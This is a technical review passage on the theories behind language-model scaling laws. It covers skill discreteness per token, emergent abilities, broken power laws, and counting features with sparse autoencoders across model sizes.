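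The absence of two groups is only weak evidence against discrete skills. Tokens differ in how predictable they are before and after a model learns the relevant skill, so all-or-nothing learning could still produce a broad spread of losses. The large contribution from high-loss tokens is also a share of the remaining loss, not of the improvement with scale. A token whose loss falls from 6 nats to zero contributes a lot to the improvement but almost nothing to the average loss afterward.

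### Tokens that depend on one skill or many

Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics to explain the gradual curves. A *monogenic* token depends on one skill, so its loss falls once. A *polygenic* token depends on several skills that models learn at different sizes, so its loss falls in several smaller steps. If most tokens are polygenic, the theory predicts mostly gradual curves.

Enough small steps can approximate any falling curve, so no single curve can rule out this reply. It is testable only if it predicts something else. For example, loss on tokens that share a skill should drop at the same moment, even if the tokens differ in the other skills they require. Separate training runs of the same size should also reach distinct loss values on a token, depending on which of the skills that token requires each run has learned.

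Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for shared moments of improvement by splitting up the loss on each token. Between two checkpoints, training moves the weights from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$. For a direction $b$ in the space of weights, movement along $b$ changes the token's loss $\ell$ by approximately

$$\left(b \cdot \nabla \ell\right)\left(b \cdot (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t)\right)$$

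plus a correction for curvature. They used directions in which the loss surface curved most strongly, and grouped tokens whose losses changed in similar ways along the same direction.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first trained a transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions of the answer but not the cases that required carrying a 1. Even in the group with the highest share of carries, only 51 per cent of tokens involved a carry. When they split the loss by direction and grouped the tokens again, the highest share rose to 97 per cent. More than a third of the new groups had a sudden change after the average loss had flattened, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did. In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, many groups matched grammatical patterns, such as "to"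 or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some of these groups improved suddenly along one direction while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth.

These results support the polygenic reply because they show separate, sudden changes within the loss on a single token. But smooth learning could produce the same pattern. If the weights follow a curved path, they move along any fixed direction for only part of the time, so progress along that direction looks abrupt. For each direction, the method also discards tokens whose loss rises, which removed about half of the tokens on average. The experiments followed small models through training, so they don't show whether skills appear one by one as models get larger.

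### Fitting a single step to every token

Wang and colleagues describe most tokens more simply. They fitted the loss on each token with one S-shaped step,

$$\ell(a) = \ell_{\text{post}} + \frac{\Delta}{1 + e^{\lambda(a-\tau)}}$$

where $a$ is the number of training steps, the amount of data or the size of the model. The step has its midpoint at $\tau$, its height is $\Delta$, and $\lambda$ sets how sharp it is. In more than 110 training runs, the fitted steps added up to nearly the measured average loss. Wang and colleagues then gave every token the same average step and kept only the differences in $\tau$. This still reproduced the rate at which the average loss fell, so they concluded that the power law comes mainly from *when* models learn each token.

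If one step describes most tokens, then most tokens are not polygenic, which contradicts the interpretation of the Pythia curves. But the fit can't establish this, because $\lambda$ is free to vary, so a token that improves gradually gets a broad step. Wang and colleagues did not test other curve shapes, and they present the formula as a way to locate the main drop, not as an exact description. Their models also covered only a 15-fold range of sizes, compared with about 340-fold for Pythia, so a token with several drops might show only one. The average could also be reconstructed without discrete skills, since any falls that are short compared with the whole run would add up in the same way.

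An artificial task, in which a transformer calculated arithmetic expressions modulo 23, allowed more control. The loss on individual expressions stayed near chance level and then fell to almost zero within a short interval. When expressions of ten different lengths were equally common, the average loss fell almost linearly instead of following a power law. This supports the idea that the mix of difficulties in the data determines the shape of the average curve.

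The same experiment counts against the assumption that frequency alone sets the order of learning. The model learned short expressions first and long ones last even though all lengths were equally common, so difficulty must have set the order.

Wang and colleagues also tried to speed up training by giving extra weight to text with many tokens that an earlier run had learned during a chosen interval. Validation loss then fell 11 per cent faster. In the arithmetic task, similar reweighting made the drops come earlier but not steeper. The discrete-skills theory predicts the earlier drops, because a skill that appears more often should reach its threshold sooner. A kernel theory would also predict faster learning, because reweighting strengthens the patterns in the favoured examples.

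### Repeating the training with different seeds

A sudden drop can also be an accident of one training run. Michaud and colleagues had only one Pythia model of each size, so a token's loss might seem to drop suddenly because one model happened to predict that token well. They suspected that in their parity task, a network's random initial weights affected which subtasks it learned.

In the January 2026 essay, Michaud reports checking this with several random seeds of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Many apparent jumps turned out to be partial progress, but some survived. This weakens the case that drops in single runs reveal skills, but it doesn't rule out that some tokens depend on one skill. Wang and colleagues reported more consistent behaviour in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the same token's loss fell at a similar time in each of three runs, though they based this on a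 few representative tokens.

A decisive experiment would be to train hundreds of models that differ only in their seeds, repeat this at several model sizes, and plot the distribution of losses on each token. If the token depends on one discrete skill, the losses should form two clusters, a low one for models that have learned the skill and a high one for the rest. As model size increases, more losses should fall in the low cluster, with few in between. If learning is gradual, the losses should form a single cluster that moves down as models grow.

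In 2023, Michaud and colleagues suggested checking whether a token's mean loss across seeds falls smoothly. But all-or-nothing learning would also give a smooth mean if the share of successful runs rises gradually with model size, as Zhao and colleagues propose. It is therefore essential to look at the whole distribution of the token's losses across seeds.

The test would work best for tokens that depend on few skills. Suppose learning all of a token's skills lowers its loss by 3 nats, each skill contributes equally, and other differences between seeds add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats. Two equal clusters form separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, which is 0.4 nats here. With more than about seven skills, the clusters would merge and the token's loss would seem to fall gradually. A single cluster would therefore not refute the polygenic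 reply, but single clusters on nearly all tokens would leave little evidence for discreteness.

Public models already allow a wider check than Michaud's. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes. Ten losses for a token at a given size could reveal a false jump, but they are too few to show reliably whether their distribution has two peaks.

Zhao and colleagues came closest to running the full test, though they used selected tasks instead of ordinary text. They made 80 copies of a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, each with its last attention layer and output layer randomly reset. They then trained each copy on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the mixture, one group of copies scored near zero and another scored at least 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing.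 The losses on the questions also formed separate clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that their distribution had a single peak ($p < 0.001$). Copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around the guessing level or better.

They also trained small transformers from 200 seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits. At many sizes, the models again split into successes and failures on 40-digit numbers, and the split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy.

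This is strong evidence that training can have all-or-nothing outcomes, but perhaps only on tasks that make them likely. The low-scoring Qwen copies had failed to learn the format of a multiple-choice answer, and the addition test used numbers longer than any in training. Scaling laws, by contrast, describe the loss on text similar to the training data. Discreteness is compatible with the single peak in the distribution of overall training loss across the Qwen copies, because an average over many tokens can have one peak even if the loss on each token has two, as long as different runs fail on different tokens.

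### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

The same question came up earlier in a dispute about *emergent abilities*, which small models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly have. Wei and colleagues reported many examples in 2022. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025).

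For example, a ten-token answer might count as correct only if every token is right. If the chance of each token being right rises from 60 to 80 to 95 per cent, and errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.6 per cent to 11 per cent to 60 per cent. The score seems to jump even though the model improved steadily on every token.

This explains some jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested model checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark. Besides accuracy, it used two continuous measures, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the choices. All three began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

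A threshold in the loss fits the simplest discrete-skills theory, in which the average loss depends only on how many skills a model has learned. Two models with the same loss should then have the same skills, even if one is larger and the other trained on more data. But the threshold on MMLU could also reflect a single skill, answering in the multiple-choice format, which Zhao and colleagues identify as the source of the sudden gains. The theory predicts a jump on a benchmark if its questions share one skill or need skills that models learn at about the same size. If models learn those skills at widely different sizes, the score should rise gradually.

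*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes how Schaeffer and colleagues decided which results count as emergent. For example, four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent get an emergence score of only 8.5, which is below the threshold despite the large jump at the end. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, concludes that metrics account for some cases, but that researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in the losses on single examples. According to the review, it is still an open question which of these transitions reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

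Even a genuine sudden drop in the loss can follow gradual learning inside the network. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied networks learning sparse parity. The loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped, but during the plateau the network steadily strengthened its response to the relevant bits, which can't lower the loss until it has found them all. A sharp drop therefore shows that a skill becomes useful suddenly, but the skill itself may form gradually. The discrete-skills theory's scaling law requires only that skills become useful suddenly.

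### Which part of the loss follows a power law

Cross-entropy combines two things that a model can improve: how highly it ranks the correct token and how much probability it assigns to each rank. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, separated them. Let $p_e$ be the share of cases in which exactly $e$ other tokens score higher than the correct one. Let $Q_e$ be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives the correct token in those cases, $C$ the sum of all the $Q_e$, and $q_e = Q_e/C$. The loss is then exactly

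$$L = -\sum_e p_e \log p_e \;+\; \sum_e p_e \log\frac{p_e}{q_e} \;-\; \log C$$

The first term, *error-entropy*, depends only on ranks. The second, *self-alignment*, measures how well the model's probabilities match its pattern of errors, and $\log C$ measures the model's confidence.

Yan and colleagues fitted power laws in model size to each quantity, using 32 models from several families. The table gives the share of variation that the fits explained for all the models together:

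| Text | Total loss | Error-entropy | Self-alignment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 84% | 86% | 36% | 2% |
| C4 (web pages) | 87% | 90% | 22% | 5% |
| GitHub (code) | 67% | 72% | 32% | 2% |

They conclude that only error-entropy follows a robust power law, and that the total loss flattens in large models because error-entropy makes up a shrinking share of it. But error-entropy fits a power law only slightly better than the total loss does, and within the Pythia and GPT-2 families the total loss fit better on C4. An irreducible loss would also explain the flattening.

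The decomposition can't show whether skills are discrete, because a token's rank changes in whole steps even when its score changes smoothly. But it could test the one-third law for training time. In the simple model behind that law, the scores are already in the right order and only their scale still has to grow, so error-entropy should stay constant while the other two terms improve. Yan and colleagues found that error-entropy fell first during training and the other terms improved later, roughly as this account requires. If falling error-entropy still produced most of the late improvement in models that follow the one-third law, the growing scale of the scores could not be the main cause.

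## Breaks and bends in scaling curves

The average loss combines many separate drops in loss on individual tokens, so its slope changes when the number or size of those drops changes. Most theories have a constant that can be adjusted to fit any measured exponent, so the straight part of a scaling curve is little evidence of its cause. A break is harder to fit because a theory must match its position, its direction and the new slope. Here, a curve steepens when the exponent of the reducible loss rises and flattens when the exponent falls.

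### Where each power law should end

In the smooth-function theory, a model of fixed size follows its resolution-limited power law only while data are scarce relative to its parameters. In the solvable version with equal exponents, the changeover comes at a dataset size proportional to $N$, so a model ten times larger keeps its slope for ten times as much data. After that, Bahri and colleagues predict

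$$L(N, D) - L(N, \infty) \propto \frac{1}{D}$$

where $L(N, \infty)$ is the lowest loss a model of that size can reach. The loss flattens towards this plateau, but its distance from the plateau shrinks with an exponent of 1 instead of $\alpha_D$. Bahri and colleagues expect the $1/D$ law to hold in ordinary training if settings such as batch size stay fixed as the dataset grows.

Michaud and colleagues sum over an endless list of skills. If the list has only $K$ entries, a model that has learned the first $n$ has

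$$L - E \propto n^{-\alpha} - K^{-\alpha}, \qquad \text{local exponent} = \frac{\alpha}{1-(n/K)^{\alpha}}$$

The curve steepens as $n$ approaches $K$, and then the loss stays at $E$.

Liu and colleagues use a lower bound on overlap that has the same form. For $\nu$ features in a layer of width $m$, this bound is proportional to $1/m - 1/\nu$, so the width exponent rises from 1 to $1/(1-m/\nu)$.

| Share of the skills learned, or width as a share of the features | Exponent, skills with $\alpha = 0.34$ | Exponent, width |
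|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.43 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.62 | 2.00 |

This steepening would be very hard to detect, because both formulas are an ordinary power law minus a constant. A fit with a free irreducible loss absorbs the constant, so it underestimates the irreducible loss but still matches the curve until the loss suddenly stops falling. Maloney and colleagues' formula for data with a finite number of patterns has the same property. If language contains a finite number of skills, the loss curve may not show beforehand that the loss is about to stop falling.

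The loss curve could also bend without the list of skills ending. If use frequencies start to fall more steeply beyond some rank, the curve steepens once the model reaches that rank, and if they fall less steeply, it flattens. The loss depends only on which skills the model has learned, so the break should come at the same reducible loss whether researchers vary parameters or data. In the simplest kernel models, a kink in the spectrum would also cause a break at the same reducible loss in both cases.

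Brill's model of separate data clusters has a different kind of switch, between the exponents of the discrete-skills theory and those of the smooth-function theory. It occurs at $c/d = \alpha$ for parameters and at $c/d = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$ for data. Because $c$, $d$ and $\alpha$ stay fixed as a model grows, the switch should appear when researchers change the data or the type of network, not partway along one curve. A single curve bends only slowly. On the boundary for data, with $\alpha = 1$, the loss is proportional to $(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln D)\,D^{-1/2}$, and its local exponent rises towards 0.5, from 0.44 at a million examples to 0.46 at a billion.

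In the horizon theory, the power law ends when the prediction horizon fills the context window. For a window of $T$ tokens, this happens at

$$D \propto T^{2\beta}$$

and the loss then flattens towards the entropy that remains with $T$ tokens of context. If 130 million tokens of Wikipedia text give a horizon of about 30 tokens and $\beta$ stays at 0.94, filling a window of 100,000 tokens would take roughly 550 trillion tokens. Developers of large models should therefore not expect to see this break.

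A break should also appear when the horizon reaches a distance where correlations start to fade at a different rate. If $\beta$ becomes $\beta'$ and $\gamma$ stays the same, the data exponent changes from $\gamma/(2\beta)$ to $\gamma/(2\beta')$. The curve steepens if the more distant correlations fade more slowly and flattens if they fade faster.

### A formula for broken power laws

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, borrowed a formula from astrophysics that joins several power laws smoothly:

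$$y = a + \frac{b}{x^{c_0}} \cdot \frac{1}{\left[1 + (x/d_1)^{1/f_1}\right]^{c_1 f_1}} \cdots \frac{1}{\left[1 + (x/d_n)^{1/f_n}\right]^{c_n f_n}}$$

Here $y$ is the loss or another score, $x$ is the quantity that grows, $a$ is the limit that $y$ approaches and $n$ is the number of breaks. With one break, the exponent is $c_0$ when $x$ is well below $d_1$ and $c_0 + c_1$ when $x$ is well above it. The constant $f_1$ sets how sharp the change is, and small values give a sharp corner. With no breaks, the formula reduces to the usual power law plus a constant, and each break adds three constants.

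The formula can describe curves that a single power law can't, such as double descent, in which performance gets worse for a while as scale increases and then improves again. Caballero and colleagues also tested how well it extrapolates by fitting it to results at smaller scales and predicting those at larger ones. It gave the best predictions on 69 per cent of image-classification tasks and 75 per cent of language tasks, while the best of four simpler formulas did so on 14 and 10 per cent.

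The broken power law has a much smaller advantage for pretraining loss, the quantity that scaling laws usually describe. It gave the best predictions of how test loss changed with more training data for three of five language models. But an ordinary power law with a constant was within about 0.2 per cent for all five, and it beat the broken power law for the smallest model. These results are good evidence of breaks in task scores but weak evidence of breaks in pretraining loss.

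Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough segments, the formula can fit any smooth curve. A good fit therefore doesn't show what caused a break. The formula's constants are also fitted to the curve, so it can't locate a break that the data have not reached. When a transformer learned four-digit addition, its curve steepened at about 415 training examples, and the formula extrapolated accurately only if the fit included runs with at least 720. To explain a break, a theory has to derive its position and the new slope from some other measurement, such as the distance at which correlations change.

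*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* uses a simpler formula, a constant plus two power laws in compute. If both coefficients are positive, the reducible loss curve can only flatten, because the term with the smaller exponent eventually dominates. Two independent limits whose losses add would produce this shape, but a finite list of skills would not.

### How an ordinary curve can seem to break

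An error in the estimated irreducible loss can make a perfect power law appear to bend. In the original Chinchilla fit, the part of the loss due to model size has an exponent of 0.34 at every model size. Setting the irreducible loss 0.02 nats too high makes the exponent appear to rise from 0.36 at 1 billion parameters to 0.47 at 100 billion. Setting it 0.02 nats too low makes the exponent appear to fall from 0.32 to 0.27 over the same range.

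*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that many curves stay flat near their initial performance before a power law begins. Including the flat early points creates a break unrelated to how the power law ends.

Poor tuning of the largest models raises their loss and flattens the curve. A change in the data mixture can bend it either way, since models on each side of the change train on different text. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends checking a fit with repeated seeds and held-out model sizes, and looking for a trend in the errors. A missed forecast is not enough to establish a break. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and those based on small models unreliable.

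Whole training curves are a more sensitive check than final losses. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) rescales the loss curves of models of different sizes to test whether they fall on a single curve. It proves that they can only if the best loss for each compute budget, minus a constant, follows a single power law. A mismatch could therefore result from a break in the power law or from subtracting the wrong constant.

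### Breaks in the data and in the loss

The scaling curve of the Pythia language models may break at the largest model. The six smaller models followed one power law, but the seventh, with 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, did not fit it well. This is weak evidence of a break, since Michaud and colleagues had only one run of that size. They also fitted the other six without an irreducible loss, which alone would put the largest model above the fitted line.

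Breaks in the statistics of text are better documented. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the frequencies of token pairs in web text follow a broken power law, even after they removed the three quarters of distinct pairs that appeared five times or fewer. But when they trained transformers on text generated from these pairs, the loss followed the clearest power laws in the study. If each pair were a separate skill, the break in the frequencies should have bent the loss curve. Either pairs are not the right units of skill, or the models all learned on one side of the break.

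WikiText's correlations change at about 32 tokens, which should also produce a break in the learning curve, but the curves in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* end roughly where the break would begin. Training on several times as much Wikipedia text would be enough to look for it, and the slope after the break could be predicted from the correlations beyond 32 tokens.

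One break in the loss itself is well established, but it comes early in training. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) found that, at every model size tested, the loss abruptly starts to fall more slowly, and its curve looks like two straight lines on logarithmic axes. Larger models reached a lower loss before the slowdown and had a steeper slope after it. The curve flattens at the break, so a finite list of skills can't be the cause. Part of the difference in later slopes could arise because larger models approach lower plateaus.

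### Forecasts for larger models

Forecasts for larger language models have not revealed a clear break, but the errors in some forecasts could easily have hidden one. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and predicted the losses of models with 60 to 600 million, with a typical error of about 8 per cent. With the original Chinchilla values, if the parameter exponent dropped from 0.34 to 0.25 at 30 million parameters, the loss at 600 million would rise by less than that error, about 6 per cent.

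*InfoLaw* (2026) provides a stricter test. Its formula, which accounts for data quality and repetition, predicted the losses of models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, including some trained on new data mixtures. All were larger than the models used in the fit. Across all held-out runs, the error averaged 0.15 per cent and reached at most 0.96 per cent. The same drop in the exponent at 1.5 billion parameters would have raised the loss at 7 billion by about 1.4 per cent, which is more than the largest error, so a break of that size is unlikely in this range.

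Two other results suggest some curvature. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla runs with up to 4 billion parameters and predicted the larger ones. The average error was 1.34 per cent for a power law and 0.79 per cent for a surface that is quadratic in the logarithms. The curved surface may do better because it captures how limited parameters and limited data interact, which would not require a break in either. Uneven tuning is also a possible explanation, because the reconstructed data lack each run's learning-rate schedule. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026), the Chinchilla formula predicted too high a loss for the largest held-out models, with about 1.07 billion parameters, whereas a flattening curve would have made its predictions too low.

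The longest extrapolation comes from particle physics. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling curve to models of particle jets, then trained five more models with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. All five results were within 0.7 per cent of the predictions. At least on that kind of data, a power law can continue without a visible break for two orders of magnitude of compute beyond the fit.

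### Missing skills that leave no break

A model can lack many skills without any sign of it in the exponent. Suppose that a network never learns a share $q$ of the skills, spread evenly over common and rare ones, perhaps because its architecture can't perform them. When it has worked through the first $n$ skills on the list, its loss is

$$L - E = c\left[q\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k^{-(1+\alpha)} + (1-q)\,\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}\right]$$

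The first term doesn't depend on $n$, so it raises the floor. The second has the same exponent as before and a smaller coefficient.

Missing even a small share of skills can raise the loss considerably. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, about 9.1 above Hoffmann and colleagues' irreducible loss. If the complete list of skills accounts for that difference, missing 1 per cent of them adds about 0.09 nats to the loss. This is more than the whole size penalty of a 100-billion-parameter model, but fitting a scaling curve would wrongly attribute it to randomness in the text.

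Comparing the loss floors of different architectures on the same text could reveal which skills a network misses, but current fits are too imprecise. The floors that Volkova and colleagues fitted for different optimisers on the same data differed by up to 0.3 nats. The exponent would change only if the share of skills missed depended on how often those skills occur. If the network missed more of the rarer skills, its loss would approach the raised floor with a *larger* exponent.

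### Adding layers without adding width

Making a model deeper while keeping its width fixed can create the break that would best separate the architectural theory from the theory of discrete skills. Liu and colleagues observed that developers seem to have scaled models from 70 to 700 billion parameters mainly by adding depth, and they expected limits on depth to matter more in that range.

In the formula that Liu and Gore later proposed, a model with the best shape owes two thirds of its size penalty to limited width and one third to limited depth. Multiplying the number of layers by $x$ multiplies the penalty by

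$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3x}, \qquad \text{local exponent} = \frac{1}{2x+1}$$

The parameter exponent falls from one third to 0.05 as the number of layers grows tenfold. Under the theory of discrete skills, the exponent should stay at about 0.34, because each skill takes a fixed number of parameters wherever those parameters are in the model.

A model with 1 billion parameters is large enough to distinguish the architectural theory from the theory of discrete skills. The experiment would start with a model with 100 million parameters, about 13 layers and a width of about 800, for which the original Chinchilla formula gives a size penalty of 0.77 nats. With ten times the layers and the same width, the penalty should be 0.54 nats under the architectural theory and 0.35 nats under the theory of discrete skills. The gap of 0.19 nats is nearly ten times the typical error of the refitted Chinchilla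 formula.

Very deep, narrow networks may be hard to train, and poor tuning would also flatten the curve. Researchers would therefore need to tune each depth separately and train a second series of networks that grow only in width. For that series, the architectural theory predicts a penalty of 0.42 nats at 1 billion parameters, while the theory of discrete skills still predicts 0.35.

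## Counting internal features across model sizes

The theories make different predictions about the features inside a larger model, so counting features at several model sizes could help choose between them. The predictions below assume plentiful data, a parameter exponent of 0.34, and models whose width and depth grow in proportion, so that width grows as $N^{1/3}$.

| Theory | Features after a tenfold increase in parameters | Other changes |
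|---|---|---|
| Discrete skills | 10 times as many in the whole model | The rarest learned feature is 22 times rarer |
| Weak superposition | 2.2 times as many in each layer | Features still hardly overlap |
| Strong superposition | The same number | Average squared overlap falls to 46 per cent |
| Smooth function | The same manifolds | Each manifold has about 10 times as many pieces |

Feature counts can be misleading if the counting method misses some features. In Liu and colleagues' small networks with strong superposition, only about $m^2/2$ features had long vectors and small overlaps, where $m$ is the width. A method that detects only those features would find 4.6 times as many after a tenfold increase in parameters, even though the smaller network already represented all of them. Weak superposition would also produce a 4.6-fold increase across the whole model if each layer represented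 different features.

A model family might also change regime as its models get larger. In the toy models of *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), narrow networks represented only some of a set of equally common features, while wide networks represented all of them. The feature count could therefore rise among small models and stay flat among large ones.

### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

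The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few directions at a time. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. For an activation vector $h$, a typical version computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

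and training minimises the average of

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second keeps most of the $z_i$ at zero, so each input uses only a few of the $F$ directions in $W_d$. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest $z_i$. The $F$ directions form a dictionary, and $F$ is usually much larger than the width of the layer.

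Researchers often call the dictionary's entries features, but the autoencoder learns these entries, and they may not correspond to anything the network uses. Researchers choose the number of entries, $F$, before training, so it doesn't measure a property of the network. They can instead count only the entries that meet a further condition, such as having an understandable meaning or matching an entry in another dictionary.

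A crosscoder compares two models by learning one dictionary for both. Each entry has a single activation but a separate direction in each model, and an entry whose direction has almost no length in one model is treated as exclusive to the other. This method can exaggerate the differences between the models. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that later work traced some apparently exclusive entries to the training objective.

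### Larger dictionaries for the same model

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders of three sizes, the largest with 34 million entries, on a middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The larger autoencoders had entries for rarer chemical elements. A concept was more likely than not to have its own entry once its frequency in the data reached roughly one over the number of entries in use.

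The discrete-skills theory predicts a similar result for larger models, but Templeton and colleagues varied the size of the autoencoder and kept the model the same.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) explains why a larger dictionary should behave this way. It assumes that the network builds its activations from a fixed list of sparse features. Under some conditions on the data, a good dictionary with $F$ entries then recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the total frequency of all features outside the $F$ most frequent. If frequencies fall as $k^{-s}$ with $s > 1$, the dictionary is guaranteed to recover about the $F^{1-1/s}$ most frequent features. For $s = 1.34$, a dictionary with ten times the entries is guaranteed to recover only 1.8 times as many features, although dictionaries in simulations recovered far more than the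 guaranteed number.

Dictionary learning therefore determines the order in which features are recovered. Larger dictionaries would find rarer features even in a network that represents every feature, so the result for chemical elements isn't evidence for discrete skills over strong superposition.

### Studies that vary the model

Few studies vary model size, and none of those described here counts features in one model family with comparable autoencoders at every size. *ScopeSAE* (2026) comes closest. It found 433 interpretable features in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 14,022 in Llama-3.1-8B, about 32 times as many in a model with 16 times the parameters. The discrete-skills theory predicts a factor of 16. The models' widths, $m$, are 896 and 4,096, so $m^2$ grows by a factor of 21.

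The measured growth is faster than either prediction, but the two models come from different families and were trained on different data. *ScopeSAE* also allowed more active entries per token in wider models, which could have raised the count. Replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions lowered the model's loss, so the autoencoder did more than describe the model.

Counting interpretable entries is questionable. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which autoencoders scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test even though their directions stayed close to their random starting values or other parts were frozen at random values. Normally trained autoencoders scored 0.90.

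*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a dictionary of 16,384 entries for each of ten models, including seven Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Its autoencoders learn how long each entry tends to stay active as the text continues. The median duration generally rose with model size, with a rank correlation of 0.89 among the Pythia models. This suggests that larger models don't just represent the same features with less overlap. But a dictionary of fixed size covers only some of a model's features, and which ones it covers may differ between small and large models. The result also fits the idea that larger models make better use of long context, which the paper proposes but does not test.

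*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) followed one model through training, using crosscoders trained on checkpoints of Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Some features were unique to one checkpoint, and others appeared in two or all three. Over training, detectors for particular tokens gave way to more abstract ones, such as a detector for nouns formed from verbs. Grammar detectors strengthened, while many low-level features faded.

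In the simplest discrete-skills theory, a network keeps the skills it has learned and adds rarer ones, so this replacement is some evidence against the theory. However, an entry can lose influence on the output while the network still represents the feature. The comparison was also less reliable for checkpoints far apart in training, where more entries never activated and the reconstructions raised the loss by about 0.35 nats.

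### Splitting, absorption and unstable entries

As a dictionary grows, several narrower entries can replace one broad entry, which is called feature splitting. This can happen even when the data contain no narrower features. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial example with exactly two true features in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 entries scored better on reconstruction and sparsity combined than the best two-entry dictionary.

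The sparsity penalty can also keep an entry from activating on inputs where it should. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, an entry for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", because a separate entry for that word already carried the information. This effect, called absorption, changes when an entry activates, so researchers may fail to match the same feature in two models.

Peng and colleagues found that splitting is less of a problem than many researchers had thought. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which convert a whole text into one vector. About 70 per cent of the entries in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger one. Some broad features disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries and returned in the largest. They no longer disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active entries per text as the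 largest, which suggests that overly strict sparsity had caused the loss.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) likewise found that some broad entries, which respond to a word without distinguishing its senses, persist in larger dictionaries. Depending on the layer, they made up 18 to 32 per cent of a word's active entries in a 32,000-entry dictionary and 22 to 33 per cent in a 128,000-entry one.

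Two autoencoders trained on the same network can also learn different dictionaries. Shi and colleagues cite a GPT-2 experiment in which 94 per cent of entries had a close match after retraining from a different random seed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 6 to 74 per cent of entries recurred between seeds, depending on the model and layer. If only 60 per cent recur within one model, a 60 per cent match between two models is no evidence that their features differ.

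Rare features matter most for testing whether larger models learn more, but they are probably also the hardest to reproduce. *Position* (2025), a case for more consistent autoencoders, found that frequent features generally reproduced better than rare ones in artificial data. This was clearest in the largest dictionaries.

### Curved features covered by many entries

Some features need more than one dimension. Shi and colleagues describe evidence that language models represent days of the week and months as circles. Each dictionary entry in a sparse autoencoder is a single direction, so the autoencoder can cover a circle or a more complicated manifold with many entries, each responding to a small part of it. Researchers who count those entries separately will overestimate the number of features.

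Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analyse this problem by adapting Brill's model of separate data clusters. Suppose that feature $k$ has a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that covering it with $n_k$ entries leaves an error proportional to $n_k^{-\beta}$. Minimising the total error for a fixed number of entries gives

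$$n_k \propto k^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one entry grows in proportion to $F$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the autoencoder keeps adding entries to common manifolds, and this number grows only as $F^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a dictionary of a million entries would cover only about 19,000 features.

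Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders behave this way. Shi and colleagues cite a study of Llama-3.1-8B in which five kinds of autoencoder used far more entries to cover manifolds than the manifolds had dimensions. Tiling therefore probably affects some counts, but the study doesn't show by how much.

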